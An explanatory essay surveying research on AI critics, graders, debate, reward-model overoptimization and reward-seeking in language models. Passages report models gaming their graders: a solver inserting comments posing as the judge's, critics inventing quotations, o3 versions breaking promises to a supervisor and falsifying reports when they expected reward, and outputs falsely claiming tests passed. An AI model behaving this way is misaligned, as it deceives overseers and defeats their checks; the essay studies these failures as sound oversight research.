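OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 from 2024, searches by argument. It reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and explains what is wrong with them. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer amounted to this check:

```python
path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
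    raise PermissionError(path)
```

CriticGPT's critique was that somebody could get around the check with a similarly named folder. The path `/safedir_private/keys.txt` also starts with `/safedir`, so the function would open it. A reader can confirm this with a single input, without trusting the critic.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained it:

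1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor rates several model-written critiques of the altered code.
4. OpenAI trains a reward model on the ratings and uses it to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

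Inserting the bugs makes the ratings more reliable, because the contractor knows what a good critique should find. On unaltered code, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries. They also think some people could surely outperform these models.

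The models reported many more invented or trivial faults than the contractors, although CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers had the software generate 28 candidate critiques and choose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *w* × number of passages criticized.

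A larger *w* favours longer lists of complaints. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

Other contractors wrote reviews by editing CriticGPT's comments, often deleting some and sometimes adding their own. These reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented faults, though more than the reviews people wrote alone. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a second reviewer preferred the joint reviews to those written without CriticGPT more than 60% of the time.

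CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it flagged a problem, a second contractor read the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

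The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped people notice faults, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged as suspicious. Some of the lower ratings may also have been mistakes, since OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about faults the critic had invented.

### A reviewer that raises fewer false alarms

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and couldn't explore a whole project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, a reviewer that OpenAI built into its coding agent Codex and that can search the entire project and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Further training on code review improved it again.

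OpenAI deliberately made this reviewer miss some faults so that its comments would be more reliable, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 20 minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes on average. At 30%, it is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. Even a correct comment may not be worth the time it takes to check, such as one about a spelling mistake in somebody's private research notes.

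When a reviewer grades code to train a model, false alarms take up no programmer's time, and OpenAI would rather have the grader catch as many mistakes as possible. The grader can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer would have to guess. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy an oversensitive grader may learn to write overly cautious code. They therefore treat the training grader and the deployed reviewer as separate products.

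By October 2025, the deployed reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment about a minor fault or make a harmless change in response to a mistaken one.

### Games that train models to be easier to check

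Critics can check work more easily when it is clearly written, but training a model only to get right answers can make its writing less clear. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, human checkers with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones.

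The researchers then trained models in a game with three roles:

| Role | What earns the most reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful prover | Writing a correct solution that the verifier rates highly |
| Deceptive prover | Writing a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly |
| Verifier | Rating correct solutions above wrong ones |

One large model served as both provers, with different instructions for each. The verifier was much smaller, typically with a thousandth of the prover's training compute. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones, and then trained the provers against it.

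Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Human checkers, who took no part in the training, also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

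The deceptive prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds. That result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. The game also needs an answer key to train the provers and the verifier, so this version can't train models on questions that nobody has answered.

Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, while a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

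*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains one model only to solve problems and a second to translate the solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. In experiments, this removed the loss of accuracy known as the legibility tax.

In debate, models argue against each other in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The best recent result is from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned tricks such as inserting comments that posed as the judge's, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model was also trained as a critic, with more reward the lower the judge's confidence in the solver, accuracy peaked at 74.7%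 and stayed near that level. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because it otherwise won almost every time by writing at length. With a weaker judge, the critic also invented quotations from the solution. People may be better judges than weak models in some debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised non-experts' accuracy on questions about science and technology from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the results for AI judges were mixed.

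### Faults that a critic can't recognize

A critic can report only the faults it recognizes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much this matters with five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and the weaker one judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers then added a critic, also played by the stronger model, that could agree or disagree with the answer.

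In three of the five critic-judge pairs, the critic lowered the judge's false-accept rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the false-reject rate about the same. In the other two, it made no difference. The critics in those two pairs were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion, and relied on that opinion instead of verifying it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily test in advance whether a critic classifies answers better than the judge it is supposed to help.

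Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The useful criticisms gave the judge something concrete to check, such as an input that would make the program fail. Asking a critic for such an input also makes invented faults easier to dismiss, because a computer can run the program on it before a person reads the complaint.

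Some faults, such as bugs spread across many parts of a program, are hard to point to, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs of that kind. A critic may also share the writer's blind spots if both are the same model, as they are in Codex. On a set of known faults, OpenAI's reviewer found a larger share of those in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex. This could be because of shared blind spots, or because the faults in Codex's code were harder to find.

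### What a critic's silence is worth

Suppose 20% of patches are faulty, and a critic complains about 10% of the sound ones. How far its silence lowers the risk depends on the share of faulty patches it catches:

| Faulty patches that the critic catches | Share still faulty among patches without complaints |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 95% | 1% |

When the weakest critic reports no fault, the risk of a fault falls only from 20% to 16%. Random testing can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, there is a 47% chance that 764 independent random tests will all miss it, which is why EvalPlus starts from inputs chosen to be awkward.

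OpenAI trained its deployed reviewer to withhold comments that are probably not worth reading, so a review with no comments is weaker evidence that the work has no faults than it would be from a reviewer that comments more often. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may still start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

The share of faults that a critic catches is also hard to measure. OpenAI tested its reviewer on faults that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed, so the test could not include faults that both had missed. Planting faults avoids this problem, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Mahmud's reviewers missed fewer planted bugs than bugs made by models. But in OpenAI's data, people found the inserted bugs harder to spot than the natural ones, partly because contractors had made them subtle on purpose and partly because somebody had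 already caught every natural bug in the set.

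## When optimizing against a rater produces work that only looks right

Faults that a critic or other grader misses do more harm once developers use its judgments to select outputs or train a model. A simple model of selection shows how much of a high score comes from good work and how much comes from features that raise the score without improving the work.

### Quality plus appeal

Suppose each candidate output has a quality *Q*, which is how well it works, and an appeal *A*, which is everything else that affects its score, such as a confident tone. The score is the sum:

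*S* = *Q* + *A*.

Suppose also that *Q* and *A* are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero. The best prediction of *Q* from *S* is then some multiple of the score, *kS*. With the right *k*, the prediction error *Q* − *kS* has no correlation with *S*, because otherwise a different *k* would predict better. Since *A* is independent of *Q*, the covariance of *Q* with *S* is just var(*Q*). That gives var(*Q*) − *k*[var(*Q*) + var(*A*)] = 0, so the expected quality of an output with score *s* is

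E[*Q* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × var(*Q*) / [var(*Q*) + var(*A*)].

On average, the best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If a score is the sum of quality and appeal, which are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 2, its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The highest-scoring output is then about 7.25 points above the mean on average, and a fifth of that, about 1.45 points, comes from quality.

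In the last column of the table, an output counts as working only if its quality is above 2, which is true of 2.3% of all candidates.

| Standard deviation of appeal | Winner's score | Expected quality | Expected appeal | Chance that the winner works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 96% |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 27% |

Selection helps in both cases, raising the success rate from 2.3% to 27% even when appeal varies more than quality. But in that case, almost three-quarters of the winners still fail despite having the best score out of 1,000. They also score twice as high as the better winners in the first row, so a high score alone doesn't show that the grader is good.

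Selection can do harm if more appealing outputs tend to be lower in quality. The multiplier *k* then becomes [var(*Q*) + cov(*Q*, *A*)] / var(*S*), which is negative if the covariance is below −var(*Q*). If quality has a standard deviation of 1, appeal has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.6, the best-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an expected quality of −0.40, worse than a random pick. Something like this happened in Gozel's interval-merging search, where the judge gave a program full marks because of its bug.

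### When a few outputs have extreme appeal

Extreme values are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one, because the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy tails can erase the benefit of strong selection. If quality and appeal are independent and appeal has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of outputs above a cut-off score falls back to the average for all outputs as the cut-off rises.

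For example, suppose appeal exceeds any value *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³. Its standard deviation is only 0.87, less than half that of the normally distributed appeal in the second row above. Quality is still normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average quality of outputs that score above each of three cut-offs.

| Cut-off score | Average quality with normal appeal (standard deviation 2) | Average quality with heavy-tailed appeal |
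|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 0.1 |

The grader with heavy-tailed errors is the better one at a cut-off of 3 but much worse at 10. Appeal exceeds 10 in one of every 1,000 outputs and quality almost never does, so nearly every output that clears the higher cut-off is an ordinary one with an extremely high score. A developer who tests a grader only at a low cut-off would not discover this.

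Developers often try to limit such effects by penalizing KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained model's outputs. Kwa and colleagues show that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score while this divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

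In the example above, appeal exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A model that produced such an output once in every 100,000 would raise its average score by at least 10, yet its KL divergence would be only about 0.0003. In the other 99,999 cases, it would behave as before. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them.

Scores from the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, though one set of random inputs gave an ambiguous result. This suggests that the errors in the scores are light-tailed too. If light-tailed errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, strong enough optimization can raise quality to any level. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

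A score with a maximum, such as a pass/fail grade, can't have a heavy tail. But once many outputs reach the maximum, the score no longer distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how real quality changes as a model is optimized for a reward model's score. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized for the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model.

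The gold score first rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

Here *α* governs the early gains and *β* governs how quickly they shrink. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the reinforcement learning curve at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *n* alone determines *d*. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the curve gives these results:

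| Candidates (*n*) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and tested its predictions up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Optimizing a larger language model brought smaller gains, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

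Gao and colleagues also derive the quality-plus-appeal formula. They point out that it can't explain the fall, because under it expected quality always rises with the score. Something else must explain the fall, such as heavier tails or a conflict between quality and appeal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Correcting for response length did not prevent the fall in quality and may have made it worse.

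Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that when qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the gain from optimization can't exceed

*σ* √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For the best of 1,000, *K* is 5.9, so the limit from *K* is 3.44 standard deviations. That is just above the 3.24 that selection with a perfect grader would achieve. Beyond a certain point the data set the limit, and more optimization can't help. More data helps only slowly, since raising that limit by about 41% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

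Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log *M*, whether or not the labels contained errors. For the smallest reward model, log *M* fitted about equally well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the square-root relationship.

Their theory also helps explain the fall. If a reward model scored each response at its expected quality given the comparisons it was trained on, optimizing for that score could never reduce average quality, and the gains would only level off. A fall therefore means that the reward model scores some responses higher than those comparisons justify.

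All three studies used a model in place of human raters. They show how one grader's score diverges from another's, but the curve for people's judgments could have a different shape.

### Training that turns a model toward its grader

Some outputs please the grader by chance, but a model could also work out what the grader wants and aim for it, which is called reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, or earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it could rig its unit tests but decides not to because a grader might notice. Such a model does good work as long as it expects the grader to catch bad work.

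Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader behaves like one that tries to help its user whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that its grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it associated with the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

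The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the models' behaviour changed much less over the run.

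Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The late version was therefore very honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so an honesty test could give a misleadingly good result if the model took it for a graded exercise. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

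The evidence is weaker on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, where the rise was smaller and did not appear for every pairing. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right one, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of the four sets. Højmark and colleagues also examined whether later versions of o3 had simply absorbed the documents better, and found that this didn't account for the results.

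The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

### Why a trait spreads

A result from evolutionary biology called the Price equation helps explain how training could produce reward-seeking. Suppose a round of training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor *w* that averages 1. If *z* is 1 for outputs with some trait and 0 for the rest, the share of outputs with the trait changes by

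E[*wz*] − E[*z*] = cov(*w*, *z*).

Suppose 20% of outputs state that all tests passed. If training multiplies the probability of those outputs by 1.2 and of the others by 0.95, their share rises to 24%. If the ratio between the two factors stays the same in every round, the share reaches 72% after ten rounds.

The factor depends on the score, and a trait's covariance with the score is its covariance with quality plus its covariance with appeal. So a trait that makes the work worse can still spread if it adds enough appeal. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version of this equation for reinforcement learning and reports that its estimates closely matched how traits changed in language models during training.

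Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

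Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, and the grader for each has a different weakness. A trick that exploits one weakness earns extra reward on 1% of the tasks, while a habit of working out what each grader rewards can earn extra on all of them, so training reinforces the habit far more often. But the habit takes effort and sometimes leads to wrong guesses, so training won't always favor it.

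### Three conditions

These results suggest that optimization produces work that only looks right when three conditions hold together.

**The grader's errors are systematic.** Random errors tend to slow training rather than misdirect it, as the arithmetic experiment with planted errors showed. *A* in the model above must therefore be a property of the output, not of the grader's mood.

**The generator can reach those errors.** A weakness in the rater does no harm if the model never produces anything that triggers it. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that their reward model would score highly. The highest-scoring string they found had a probability of about e^−1340 under their language model, so best-of-*n* selection would never have found it. Reinforcement learning can find less likely outputs because it builds on each success. A reward-seeking model may find even less likely ones, since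 it can search for weaknesses deliberately.

**Seeming right is easier than being right.** If a model can already do a task well, it can easily score highly with honest work, and training is unlikely to favour anything else. This was true of two of Gozel's four tasks, but not of the contested experiment on human approval, where most of each story was missing.

Removing any one of these conditions should greatly reduce the problem. For example, bad work has little chance of passing when it is easy to check. The third condition is the hardest to judge in advance because it depends on the grader as well as the model.

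### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 study in which a simulated robot learned backflips, believes that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepts that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but says that if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than find it alone. Jason Wei gives other examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check, and a website such as Instagram takes years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

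John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that verification seems easier than generation because people choose biased examples. They often think of equations and passwords, which belong to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Outside that class, verification can be harder than generation. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

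The disagreement matters for how far people can rely on AI systems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth writes that if checking were generally easy, delegating work would be generally viable too. Wentworth doubts that checking is generally easy.

Much of the dispute disappears once we specify what the check has to establish. A critic can show that a program is faulty with one input that makes it fail, which anyone can run, but showing that it has no faults requires ruling out failure on every input. Leike's example is about finding a fault, while a person deciding whether to rely on the program has to establish that there are none. Wei's website has the same problem, since a visitor can see that the pages load but not that the site is secure.

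| Work | Easy to confirm | Hard to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A program | This input makes it fail | No input makes it fail |
| A Lean proof | Every step follows | The formal statement means what its author intended |
| A plan with written rules | Every precondition is met | The rules leave out nothing important |
| A research proposal | A dataset it needs does not exist | The method will work |

Leike's view fits the middle column and Wentworth's fits the last. The last column is almost empty for a sudoku, because the rules cover everything that matters, but it contains nearly everything important about a research agenda.

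After optimization, a critic's failure to find faults is even weaker evidence that an output is good, because selection favors the outputs whose faults the critic is least likely to find. Checking could therefore be easy for typical outputs and still fail for the ones a developer ends up with.

A reviewer can refuse to decide, unlike a procedure that must determine whether any given program stops. If a program comes without a proof or a short argument the reviewer can follow, the reviewer can reject it and ask for a program that is easier to check. This wrongly rejects some work, since sound work may have no simple justification. The approach works well for a sorting function and may work for much larger programs, as the formally verified version of zlib suggests. A research agenda may have no version that is easy to check, in which case a reviewer who insisted on one would reject everything.
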